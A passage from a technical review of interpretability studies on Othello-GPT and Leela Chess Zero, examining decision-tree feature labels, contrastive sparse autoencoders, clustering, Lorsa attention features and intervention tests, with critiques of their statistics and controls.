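These figures don't fit the main results. Zhang reports that both methods exceeded 0.9 for 70.9% of transcoder features and 70.3% of autoencoder features. In the main results, the single tree alone exceeds 0.90 for 66.7% and 49.8%, and requiring the other method to exceed it too cannot raise the share. The two analyses must have used different trees or different data, so the 13–20% may be too low.

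Missing facts are still a plausible explanation. The thesis lists counts of legal moves and their spread over the board, but no fact such as "square 17 is a legal move", which the last layer has to compute. A tree would need to derive that from the squares in up to eight directions. A forest can also fail for other reasons, such as too few examples or a feature that follows no clean rule.

### How much a tree can fit by chance

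A feature needs only three active and three inactive examples to enter the analysis. If the 700 facts were independent coin flips, each would match all six examples with probability 1 in 64, so about 11 would fit perfectly by luck. With 30 examples of each kind, the chance of even one perfect match would be practically zero. Such chance matches are therefore a problem only for rare features.

Validation data expose most rules that fit by chance, because such rules soon fail on new examples. They work less well here because a feature with six examples leaves very few for validation, and because Zhang chooses the depth of the tree on the same validation score that the thesis reports, which allows up to ten chances to get a good score by luck. For one layer 4 feature with 30 active examples, the tree has a perfect score and the forest reaches only 0.929. Zhang thinks the forest overfitted, but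 the tree may have scored well by chance. A third set of games, used only for the final score, would help to settle this.

Using equal numbers of active and inactive examples is a bigger problem, as it was for the invented check feature. More validation data of the same kind would not fix it. Suppose a feature is active in 2% of positions, which is typical of the transcoders in the first five layers, and its label matches every active position and 1% of the inactive ones. The label's F1 is 0.995 in a balanced sample but only about 0.80 in ordinary games. Some of the labels that score above 0.99 could be this inaccurate in ordinary games.

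Testing a label on new games also cannot show which of two facts a feature tracks if the two always occur together. A transcoder feature in layer 2 has the label "all four corners are occupied and the left, bottom and right edges are full", with an F1 of 0.993. In Zhang's example game, it is active only after the last move. "The game is over" would be a simpler label, and nothing suggests that the network checks the corners.

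Ownership labels have a similar weakness. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the 8×8 board can be predicted without a network, using only who placed each disc and ignoring all flips. These predictions were right for 81% of squares, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state. A feature that records who played on square 8 could therefore be labelled "the opponent owns square 8". Positions where that disc has since changed colour would distinguish who played there from who owns the square. The network does compute flips somewhere, since Garg's linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99%, but a particular feature may still ignore them.

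Zhang did not run the same analysis on a network with random weights. That control would matter most in layer 0, where many labels only record whether someone has played on a square, because even a random network might preserve some of that information from its input.

### Six interventions in one game

Zhang also changed features while the network was running. The first four tests used transcoders and the last two used autoencoders.

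| Change | Probability measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "the last move was 32" with "the last move was 18" (layer 0) | Move 17, legal only after 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| Remove nine features for an opponent's disc on 8 (layer 4) | Move 6, legal only without that disc | 0.02% | 7.4% |
| Remove "nobody has played on 19" at every step (layer 0) | Move 19 | 40.5% | 8.5% |
| Remove a feature with an eight-level tree (layer 1) | All legal moves | 75.1% | 91.4% |
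| Remove "nobody has played on 16" (layer 2) | Move 16, at one step | 9.5% | 0.02% |
| Remove ten features for an opponent's disc on 20 (layer 4) | Four moves legal only without that disc | 20.0% | 34.1% |

The swap is the most convincing test, because the label predicts both which moves should lose probability and which should gain it. The probability on moves that were legal only after 32 dropped from 12.7% to 0.2%. In the two tests of an opponent's disc, removing an unrelated feature changed almost nothing.

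For the eight-level tree, the network was giving a quarter of its probability to illegal moves before the change, and removing the feature reduced that error. This shows that the feature had an effect, but it doesn't test whether the complicated label is right. The last test also has a strange starting point, because the network is nearly always right but was giving 20% of its probability to four illegal moves. Zhang got clearer evidence by repeating the test for square 14, where the probability rose from 1.1% to 21.8%.

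All six tests come from one 32-move game, and Zhang presents them as case studies. They show that the network uses some of its well-labelled features, but they can't show what share. Removing the features for the disc on square 8 in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect.

### Trees fitted to raw neurons

Singh and colleagues had already fitted trees to the neurons of the original 8×8 Othello-GPT, without an autoencoder. Each tree predicts how strongly a neuron activates, using at most four tests on who owns each square, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Simpler methods, such as a linear model with few inputs, did worse.

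Each path through the tree that leads to strong activation becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and the label joins these lists with "or". One such list might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". These conditions make C0 a legal move, because a disc placed there would trap the opponent's disc at D1 along the diagonal.

Singh and colleagues' interventions cover far more positions than Zhang's. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They turned off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then tested positions from 500 games in which only one of the two patterns was present. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when the pattern matching the disabled neurons was present and 3.1 points when the other was. Large drops were more specific to the matching pattern.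 Away from the centre, the probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the matching pattern and 0.76% with the other. The labels therefore identify neurons that matter for the right pattern, but other parts of the network can usually compensate when those neurons are turned off.

Zhang argues that polysemantic neurons limited these earlier trees and that sparse features removed the limit, allowing F1 scores above 0.99. The two sets of scores are hard to compare because Singh and colleagues used shallow trees to predict how strongly a neuron activated, while Zhang predicted only whether a feature was on, with deeper trees, balanced samples and a smaller board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) also reports F1 scores above 0.99 for raw neurons, describing 610 that match a set of legal-move patterns at that level in tests on 60,000 positions.

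### Stable discs, or just corners?

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT learns layer by layer*, looked for features that track a more strategic concept, disc stability. A disc is stable if nobody can flip it for the rest of the game, and good players value such discs. They computed which discs were stable in 104,000 positions and compared the results with autoencoder features from each layer of an Othello-GPT. Features that identified a stable disc on some square with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4.

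Corners have the highest scores, at about 0.95. A disc in a corner is always stable, so "the corner is stable" means the same as "the corner is occupied". The program counts an edge disc as stable if it is next to a stable disc, so a chain of stable edge discs must start from an occupied corner. A feature that detects only the corner would therefore score well on the neighbouring squares too, which may explain the scores along the edges. In layer 2, the feature with the best score for one corner also has high scores for the next squares along that edge.

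The program's rule is also wrong in some positions, because it ignores colour. If Black holds a corner and White has the disc beside it, Black can still trap that disc by playing on its other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may represent corners and edges instead of stability. The results also varied between their two training runs. The network learned from random moves, so even a true stability feature would not be evidence of planning.

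### A network of many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* proposes that the network tracks the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One rule is that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule fails when the discs on B4 or C4 are not flipped, and later layers then have to correct the error. Other neurons detect patterns that make a move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and for 75.2% of them at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 is an accurate detector.

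He et al. traced one such local rule through features. Three features for discs played on a line, at three different moves, together activated a feature for the middle disc having changed colour. This feature behaves like a logical "and" of the other three.

Zhang sees the fall from 58.1% to 1.8% as support for this account, with simple rules in the early layers and complex combinations later. But under this account the later layers should also contain precise pattern detectors, and the work on raw neurons found them there. Singh and colleagues found that the neurons easiest to describe with rules were in layers 5 and 6 of eight. The low share in Zhang's last layer may therefore come partly from the strict threshold and the list of facts. Adding the legal-move patterns to that list would test this directly.

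The network's mistakes are also consistent with this account. When Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games, 115 contained an illegal move, which an exact program would never make. This is only weak evidence, since a network that had learned a general procedure imperfectly could also make illegal moves.

Commenters on the 2024 post questioned whether local rules and an algorithm are really alternatives. A normal program for finding legal moves also makes many small checks, one after another. Othello-GPT has to make many of them at once, because replaying a game move by move could take 60 steps and the network has only eight layers. One commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. The network has something close to an algorithm, carried out in parallel, if the same few patterns recur at every square and in every direction, but "many local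 rules" is the better description if each part of the board has its own exceptions. The labels collected so far could help answer this by showing whether each rule has matching versions when the board is rotated or reflected.

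## Leela Chess Zero: features sorted by clustering

The labels for Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT describe one position at a time, but a plan in chess runs over several moves. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) looked for features in Leela that separate good continuations from worse ones. A clustering algorithm then arranged the features in a tree, which Poupart calls an automated taxonomy, though its groups have no labels. Poupart also ran several checks for spurious correlations, with mixed results.

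### Pairs of better and worse lines

The idea of comparing continuations comes from Schut and colleagues' work on AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play from a starting position, called the root. Schut and colleagues paired the line it ranked highest with lower-ranked lines from the same search. A line might rank higher because it increases something useful, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoids something harmful, such as losing a piece. The two lines might also be about equally good, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. Such pairs are easy to filter out because the search gives both lines similar values and explores them about equally often.

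Poupart used a version of Leela with a convolutional network, which receives the current board and the seven before it. The roots are random positions from about 20,000 games between chess engines, with 200,000 roots for training and 20,000 for testing. Poupart chose the lines without search. A formula combining the network's outputs picked the moves of the better line, and the worse line came from sampling among the remaining moves.

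"Better" therefore means preferred by this formula. In test matches, all eight versions of the formula that Poupart reports did worse on average than following the network's policy, though the best nearly matched it. Poupart also doesn't mention filtering out pairs of equally good lines, so some pairs may contain no real difference.

Each input to the autoencoder joins two activation vectors for the same square. One comes from the root $s_0$ and the other from a position $t$ moves later, on either the better line (+) or the worse one (−):

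$$h^{+} = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^{+})], \qquad h^{-} = [h(s_0);\, h(s_t^{-})]$$

The joined vector has 256 numbers. The autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time, and it recovers 81% of the variance.

### The contrastive loss

Poupart divides the features into two sets. The common features, $c$, should describe whatever the two inputs share, especially the root. The differentiating features, $d$, should describe what is present on only one of the lines. The contrastive loss pushes features into these roles:

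$$L_{\text{contrast}} = \lVert c^{+} - c^{-} \rVert_1 + \lVert d^{+} \odot d^{-} \rVert_1$$

The first term adds up the differences in each common feature's strength between the two lines. In the second term, $\odot$ multiplies each differentiating feature's strength on one line by its strength on the other, so the product is zero unless the feature is active on both.

In a made-up example, White has already castled at the root, and only the better line brings a white rook to attack Black's queen. One feature tracks castling and has a strength of 2 on both lines. Another tracks the rook's attack, with a strength of 1.5 on the better line and 0 on the worse one. If castling is the common feature and the attack is the differentiating one, the loss is

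$$|2 - 2| + 1.5 \times 0 = 0$$

With the roles reversed, it is

$$|1.5 - 0| + 2 \times 2 = 5.5$$

The contrastive loss is added to the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. Another reconstruction term trains the common features to rebuild the root's activations on their own, which discourages the differentiating features from storing information about the root.

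Finally, Poupart trains a linear probe $\mathcal{P}$ on the differentiating features to tell the better line from the worse one, using the loss

$$L_{\pm} = -\log \mathcal{P}(d^{+}) - \log\left(1 - \mathcal{P}(d^{-})\right)$$

If the probe outputs a probability of 0.8 that the better line is better and 0.3 that the worse line is better, the loss is 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 1.39.

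The contrastive terms allow features that mean very little. A differentiating feature that has memorised one line is never active on both lines of a pair, so its product is always zero and it isn't penalised. A common feature that has memorised one root is equally strong on both lines, so it isn't penalised either. A differentiating feature can also be active only on the worse line, and may then represent a mistake instead of a plan.

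### Two features picked by hand

To interpret a feature, Poupart finds the squares where it is strongest and then displays its strength across the whole board. Poupart shows two features this way, with two boards each, and acknowledges that the examples are cherry-picked. Each board is among the 16 samples that most activate its feature.

Poupart links the first feature to protection. On one board it is active on the king's square, a square where kings are traditionally safe, and the path between the two. On the other, Black's king is in serious danger and bringing back the queen might help. The second feature seems to represent a rook threat, and it applies to both colours. On one board a black rook should move to the highlighted square to give check, and on the other a white rook should capture a knight.

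These interpretations are plausible, but two boards are not enough to rule out others. The rook boards would also fit the label "the square where the best move ends", and the rooks could be a coincidence. A program could test the rook label by listing every square where a rook can give check or win a piece, then measuring the label's precision and recall. "Protection" would be harder to test because it covers both moving a king to safety and bringing back a defender. Lin and colleagues later tested labels for Leela's features with rules and interventions.

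### The case against a language-model labeller

Poupart acknowledges that reading boards by hand takes too much work to cover a whole autoencoder. Alternatives included a language model, as in Bills and colleagues' work with GPT-4, or a model that can also handle images. Poupart decided against both because they are hard for people to supervise and add another black box. In discussing the study's limits, Poupart suggests that keeping a person involved may be the only way to avoid this second black box, especially in subjects that need expert knowledge.

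Automated labels for chess features can be hard to check. If a language model labels a feature "prepares a minority attack", only a fairly strong player could tell whether the boards support the label. A second language model scoring the label might make the same mistakes as the first.

However, people can test a label on new positions without understanding how the labeller chose it. Zhang's decision trees also avoid the objection, since a person can follow every step of a short tree. People can inspect clustering too, but they have to work out for themselves what the clusters mean. In the Diplomacy study, a language model both grouped and described the features, which at least produced claims that others could check.

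### From activation patterns to a tree

Poupart used agglomerative clustering, which starts with every feature in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. A made-up example with four features and four squares shows the steps:

| Feature | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
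| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The distance between two features is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. A and B are closest, at a distance of 1, so they merge first. C and D merge next, at a distance of 2. The two pairs merge last, at a distance of about 5.5, which is the average distance between a feature in one pair and a feature in the other.

A dendrogram shows these mergers as a tree, with each merger drawn at the distance where it happens. Cutting the tree at a height of 3 gives two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}. Cutting it at 1.5 gives three groups, {A, B}, {C} and {D}, because C and D have not yet merged at that height. A reader can therefore choose a coarser or more detailed grouping of the same features by choosing where to cut.

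Real activation patterns are far longer than four numbers, so Poupart first shortened them with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each feature as a mixture of a smaller number of recurring patterns. Many features were outliers, but some formed clusters.

The algorithm produces a tree from any data, including random numbers, so getting a tree doesn't show that the features form natural groups. Poupart could have tested this by shuffling each feature's activations across the samples and building a second tree. If the real tree had many more mergers at short distances than the shuffled one, the groups would be hard to explain as chance.

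### Why the feature directions gave no groups

Poupart also tried to find the clusters in the features' directions instead of their activations, but this didn't work. For two of the clearest clusters, the directions of features in the same cluster were no more similar than those of features in different clusters.

Autoencoder features often have nearly perpendicular directions, which leaves little similarity to group them by. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of networks trained on data from single cells, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.0007 between directions, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Directions were barely more similar within groups of related features than across different groups. The groups were visible only in a map of which features were active together.

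The sparsity penalty may contribute to this. Two features with almost the same direction are largely redundant, so the penalty discourages using both on one input. Features that are often active on the same square would therefore tend to point in different directions.

Language models can behave differently. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered the features of Gemma-2-2b twice, once by which features are active together and once by direction. They compared the results using adjusted mutual information, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and repeated the comparison with shuffled groups. Agreement was 954 standard deviations higher for the real groups than for the shuffled ones. Features for code and mathematics, for instance, formed a group under both methods.

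The difference may arise because Li and colleagues counted two features as active together if both appeared in the same block of 256 tokens. Two code features can share a block without being active on the same token, so the sparsity penalty does not push them to point in different directions. Poupart's samples are single squares. Grouping Leela's features by which ones are active anywhere on the same board would show whether the size of each sample matters.

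### Rare, overactive and memorised features

Poupart compared the two sets of features on held-out data:

| Measure | Common features | Differentiating features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on under 0.1% of samples | 153 | 0 | 153 |
| Active on over 10% of samples | 58 | 119 | 177 |
| Entropy over squares | 2.18 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Entropy over lines | 2.81 | 3.24 | 3.02 |
| Probe F1 | 0.537 | 0.566 | 0.578 |
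| Probe precision | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.584 |
| Probe recall | 0.534 | 0.557 | 0.571 |

Activation frequency helps to identify features that could match a label by luck, because both very rare and very common features carry this risk, as in the Chess-GPT and Othello studies. Poupart counts the 153 rare features as dead and concludes that the common set is too specialised and the differentiating set too general. The 177 overactive features are each active on over a tenth of samples, so together they must account for about a quarter or more of the 73 features active on an average input.

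Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity is spread. If $p_i$ is the share of the activity that falls on square $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is zero for a feature active on only one square and, with natural logarithms, 4.16 for one spread evenly over all 64. Poupart doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but if it is e, 2.18 and 2.33 correspond to even spreads over about nine and ten squares.

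A feature with low entropy over squares may only be tracking a location. One feature that Poupart lists as unwanted is active mostly on a1, where one of White's rooks starts. Someone looking at the boards that activate it most strongly might see many rooks and label it "rook", although the feature would stay active after the rook had left. Low entropy doesn't prove that a feature only tracks a location, because a real feature for castling would also be limited to a few squares.

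Entropy over lines works the same way and can reveal features that have memorised a few lines. Again using natural logarithms, the entropies of 2.81 and 3.24 correspond to an even spread over about 17 and 26 lines, which is very few for a test set with 20,000 roots. Poupart concludes that the common features have overfitted certain lines and act somewhat like look-up tables, but doesn't count how many. One example is a feature that is active on almost every square of one board and on none of another.

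The held-out data may also be less independent than they seem. The 200,000 training roots come from about 20,000 games, or about ten per game. Poupart describes splitting the data by board, and if positions from the same game ended up on both sides of the split, a feature that had memorised a game in training could still be active in the test.

### Can the features tell a better line from a worse one?

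The differentiating features are supposed to capture what makes one line better than the other. If they only captured accidental differences between particular lines, a probe trained on them should do no better than chance on new lines. Poupart's probe had an F1 of 0.537 with the common features and 0.566 with the differentiating ones. Poupart writes that the common features did better, but precision and recall are also higher with the differentiating features, so that sentence is probably a mistake.

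The probe's results are weak. If the test contains equal numbers of better and worse lines, the precision and recall imply that the probe was right about 54% of the time with the common features, 57% with the differentiating ones, and 58% with both. F1 is a poor measure here because always answering "better" would give an F1 of 0.667, higher than any of the probes achieved.

If the common features were equally strong on both lines, as the loss is meant to ensure, a probe could not use them to tell the lines apart. The probe scored 54% with them, which suggests either that the separation is incomplete or that the result is partly noise, and Poupart gives no margin of error.

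The scores may be low because the samples are single squares, and one square often reveals little about who is winning. Any equally good lines in the data would also be impossible to separate. A probe on the original activations would show how much information was available, and a probe on an ordinary autoencoder would show whether the contrastive loss helped.

### Two ways of clustering the positions

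As another check, Poupart clustered the test samples instead of the features, once using the common features and once the differentiating ones. If both sets had produced the same clusters, the distinction between them would have had no substance. The clusters hardly matched, with correlations of about 0.1 even for the best-matching pairs.

The two clusterings would also fail to match if they were unreliable. Poupart could have tested for this by splitting each set of features in half and clustering the halves separately. If the two halves of the common set matched each other but not the differentiating set, the difference between the sets would be real. Li and colleagues' shuffled groups controlled for the opposite case, in which two clusterings match.

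Poupart then measured how mixed each cluster was. The published entropy for better and worse lines averages 2.5 for clusters based on common features and 2.9 for the others. Both figures are impossible, because the entropy of two categories cannot exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2. The columns for line quality and for individual lines have probably been swapped, in which case the correct figures are 0.57 and 0.62, which correspond to splits of about 26 to 74 and 31 to 69. Small clusters would be somewhat uneven by chance, so neither clustering clearly sorts good lines from bad. Poupart also found no clear distinction between the two clusterings and concluded that both feature sets contain overly specific features that should be removed.

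### What an unnamed tree leaves out

Even without feature names, Poupart's tree can save a reader some work by showing which features are near-duplicates, which are worth examining together and which resemble no others. If several neighbouring features turned out to involve rooks, the reader would have a reason to check the rest of that branch for rook features.

The tree is not evidence that its branches stand for chess concepts. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, say that every node in a meaningful hierarchy should be understandable, and that a parent should be more general than its children and active whenever any of them is. "Rook threat" could be the parent of "rook threatens the queen", for example. Most of these requirements cannot be tested on Poupart's dendrogram, because its branching points only record mergers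 and have no activations. Even in hierarchies made of real features, from autoencoders trained on images, Grandien and colleagues often found that a narrow feature suppressed the general one that should have been active with it.

Readers can compare a tree with outside knowledge when the items in it have names. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) presents a dendrogram from an image-recognition network whose branches end in types of animal. The first split separates mammals from other animals, and much of the rest follows biological classification. A chess player could judge Leela's tree in the same way if its features had labels.

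Other researchers have grouped features first and then named the groups. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) grouped features from scientific abstracts by which ones were active together, then had GPT-4o describe each group and predict which abstracts would activate it. The median F1 for these predictions was between 0.73 and 0.86, depending on the autoencoder and the field, but well under half of the features belonged to a group that passed the quality threshold. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) bases each group's description on typical members, extreme members and features just outside the group. The last kind helps prevent overly broad descriptions.

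Workshop reviewers raised similar objections to Poupart's study, *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024). Poupart lists their main criticisms on the paper's web page, including the lack of labelled clusters, the small number of examples and the missing comparison with ordinary autoencoders. Poupart agreed that it wasn't clear how anyone would use the clustering in practice and considered removing it.

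### Describing a later position is not planning

Even a fully labelled tree would leave open whether Leela plans, because the second half of each input comes from running Leela on the later position, after the moves have been made. A rook-threat feature may therefore just describe a threat that is already on the board. To show planning, a researcher would need to find signs of the threat in the activations at the root, before the rook has moved. A first step would be to train a probe on the root's activations alone to predict which differentiating features will be active on the better line. The probe would need a control that uses only the root's board, since some threats are easy to predict from where the pieces stand.

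In a poster with the same title, Poupart added an ablation test on Lichess puzzles. The test removes one feature at a time and measures the effect on the network's predictions and on the reconstruction. Contrastive features had more effect on the predictions, while ordinary autoencoder features had more effect on the reconstruction. This is better evidence that the contrastive features matter for play. However, Poupart's name for the effect on predictions, "planning impact", is an overstatement, because removing a feature that only marks an undefended piece could also make the network miss the solution to a puzzle.

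Schut and colleagues used a more demanding test of whether a concept is useful. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. The test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Poupart's features have not been put through a comparable test, so many of them may separate particular lines without representing anything that would help a player choose a move.

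## Leela Chess Zero: tactical labels tested by rules and interventions

In April 2026, Lin and colleagues published labels for 21 features of BT4, a newer Leela network than the one Poupart studied. People wrote the labels, and each has a rule that a program can check. In one position, the researchers also altered several of the features and recorded how the move probabilities changed. Poupart's clusters of Leela features had no names, and no test linked them to a particular move.

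BT4 plays well without search. It finds 99.6% of mates in one and 70.7% of mates in five, and it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes the same network, BT4 has about 191 million parameters. It scores each move by combining the activations of the square the piece leaves (the source) and the square it reaches (the target). Other squares can affect the score only by passing information to those two in earlier layers.

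### Look-ahead in an older Leela network

Jenner and colleagues had already found that activations on some squares hold information about future moves. They used a Leela network with 109 million parameters and 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. In one puzzle, White checks with a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes the knight, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. If Leela plays the knight move because of the rook move, the activations on h4 should affect its choice before either piece has moved.

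To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece. They picked changes that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations of one square with those from the changed board. In layer 10, replacing the square where the player's second move will land had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the changed square and the first move's target, the most influential other square lowered it only to about 37%.

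A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The single connection that Jenner and colleagues cut, as described in the first section, runs from the later target square back to the earlier one. They also found 78 attention heads, out of 360, that link squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. (An attention head is a part of the network that passes information between squares.)

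*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer puzzles. The network contained some information about the player's fourth move, though the probe's accuracy was low. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The attention head with the important connection matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. When the first three moves all end on different squares, no single head matters much.

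These experiments show which squares matter, but not what their activations represent. The information on h4 could concern a rook move, a check or a checkmate, and labelled features offer a way to tell these apart.

### Features for attention

Transcoders cover only the MLP, so Lin and colleagues also needed features for the attention layers to follow information from one square to another. They used low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had introduced for language models. Like a neuron, an attention head can have several functions, and a single function can be spread over several heads. About a quarter of the units that He and colleagues extracted were spread over more than one head.

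Lorsa replaces a few dozen attention heads with thousands of simpler ones, which Lin and colleagues call features. The strength of a Lorsa feature on square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a single number calculated from the activations of square $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$. The feature then adds its fixed direction to the output on square $i$, multiplied by $z_i$. Training makes the features' combined output match the original attention layer, using only the 30 strongest on each square.

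Suppose a feature is active on the squares that White's bishop controls, and the bishop is on d3. On h7, the feature gives d3 a weight of 0.9, and $v$ is 4 on d3, so d3 contributes 3.6. If the other squares together contribute 0.1, the feature's strength on h7 is 3.7, and nearly all of it comes from the bishop's square. With this breakdown, called the z-pattern, a label can include both where the feature is active and which piece makes it active.

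Activations on single squares also make transcoder features easier to label. For example, a feature that is active only on the opponent's two knights has few possible labels. In the network that Monroe and colleagues trained, many tactical features activate most strongly on the squares involved in a fork or a pin.

Lin and colleagues trained 16,384 transcoder features and 16,384 Lorsa features for each of BT4's 15 layers, or about 490,000 in total. The training data covered 800 million squares, or 12.5 million positions. The features recover more than 60% of the variance in every layer's output, and they recover the least for attention in the middle layers. An explanation built from these features can therefore miss a substantial part of what BT4 computes. The interventions partly avoid this problem because they add or subtract feature directions in the original network, which otherwise runs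 as usual.

### Eight categories and their rules

Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where a feature was most active, wrote a label, and wrote a rule to test the label. The rule for "opponent's knight" is that the feature should be active on squares with an opponent's knight. They sorted the 21 labels into eight categories, counting source and target squares separately. The table gives at least one example from each category.

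| Category | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Source square | Square the chosen piece will leave | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Target square | Square the chosen piece will reach | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Value | Position with a predicted value above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Capture | Opponent's piece that a pawn can take | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Tactic | Square where the player's queen or rook gives checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
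| Tactic | Square where the opponent's queen or rook may soon give check | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| Spatial relation | Square of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| Spatial relation | Square that an opponent's rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Piece movement | Square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |

The rules for tactics are the most complicated. For the second tactic in the table, the program checks whether an opponent's queen or rook could give check from the square, could reach it within two moves, and has at most two pieces in the way. Another rule tests for skewers, in which a check forces the king to move and exposes the queen or rook behind it. The skewer label has a precision of 71.5% and a recall of 11.6%.

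Some rules test only part of the label. The checkmate label's rule counts any square where the queen or rook gives check. Since every checkmate is also a check, the label's precision for checkmate is at most 64.5% and probably lower. The published rule for the rook label mentions a knight, which must be a mistake because knights do not defend along ranks.

Precision also needs to be compared with chance. A random square has a 1 in 64 chance of being the source of the chosen move, so 88% precision is far above chance. The 100% precision for squares of the same colour as the king's square is less impressive, because half the board fits that label. A feature that tracked a bishop on the king's colour would also be active only on those squares, so the correct label might be narrower. The low recall of 8.6% is consistent with this explanation.

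Tactical labels are the least precise. Karvonen and colleagues accepted a label for Chess-GPT only if its precision was at least 95%. Eleven of the 21 labels for BT4 would meet that threshold, including only one of the six tactical labels. Lin and colleagues chose these 21 features because they were interpretable, so the table cannot show how many of the other features have a clear meaning.

### The 10% threshold and a recall of 1.7%

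A feature counts as active on a square only if its strength there exceeds 10% of its maximum. If the maximum is 20, a strength of 1.9 counts as zero. Without this threshold, weak activations on irrelevant squares would count as errors and lower precision. But the threshold can also reduce recall by excluding weak activations on the right squares.

The calculations use at most 1,000 activations per feature. If the source-square feature reached that limit, about 880 of its activations were on the source of BT4's preferred move. Its recall of 1.7% means it is active on roughly one source square in 59, so the sample would have contained about 52,000 source squares, one for each position.

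The label is therefore accurate when the feature is active, but it is far too broad to predict when the feature will be active. Lin and colleagues believe feature splitting is the cause. If they are right, covering every source square would take at least 59 such features.

They do not test that explanation. A feature could also drop out because only 30 transcoder features can be active on a square and others are stronger, even if its label still applies. One could separate the two causes by fitting a decision tree, as Zhang did for Othello, to the source squares alone. If the tree could predict which of those squares activate the feature, its conditions would provide the missing part of the label.

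### Ratings by three players

The three chess players who compared transcoder features with neurons for Lin and colleagues also scored Lorsa features. They rated both complexity and consistency, without knowing which kind of unit they were rating. Their playing strengths were above 2100, 2000 and 1000.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
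| Neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The comparison puts Lorsa at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues hid the z-patterns to keep the test blind, so the players saw where a Lorsa feature was active but not which squares caused the activation. In a small language model, He and colleagues found little difference between Lorsa and sparse autoencoder features when a language model wrote and scored the labels. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons and worse in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

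A high consistency score means that a feature's activations seem to have something in common, but doesn't show that any particular label is right. The players could give a 5 to a feature that is always active on knights, even if it tracked the squares those knights defend from.

### A checkmate that BT4 does not choose

Lin and colleagues tested several labels in a position where White can give checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7+). BT4 gives the highest probability, 35.8%, to taking a knight with a pawn (fxg7+). The checkmate gets 28.8%, and an exchange of queens (Qxd7) gets 26.1%. This mistake is unusual for BT4, which finds 99.6% of checkmates in one.

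To find the features behind a move, Lin and colleagues ablate each active feature in turn and measure how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential ones, 200 in this case, then ablate them again to see which later features each one affects. They call the resulting network of features a reasoning pathway. From the pathways for these three moves, they draw three findings, which they test with the following changes:

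| Change | Qxh7+ before | Qxh7+ after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link from the bishop on d3 to h7 in three features | 28.75% | 23.35% |
| Push the same three features past zero | 28.75% | 0.7% |
| Copy "an opponent's rook defends this square" from g7 to h7 | 28.75% | 9.32% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 28.8% | 91.7% |
| Ablate the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 28.8% | 90.6% |

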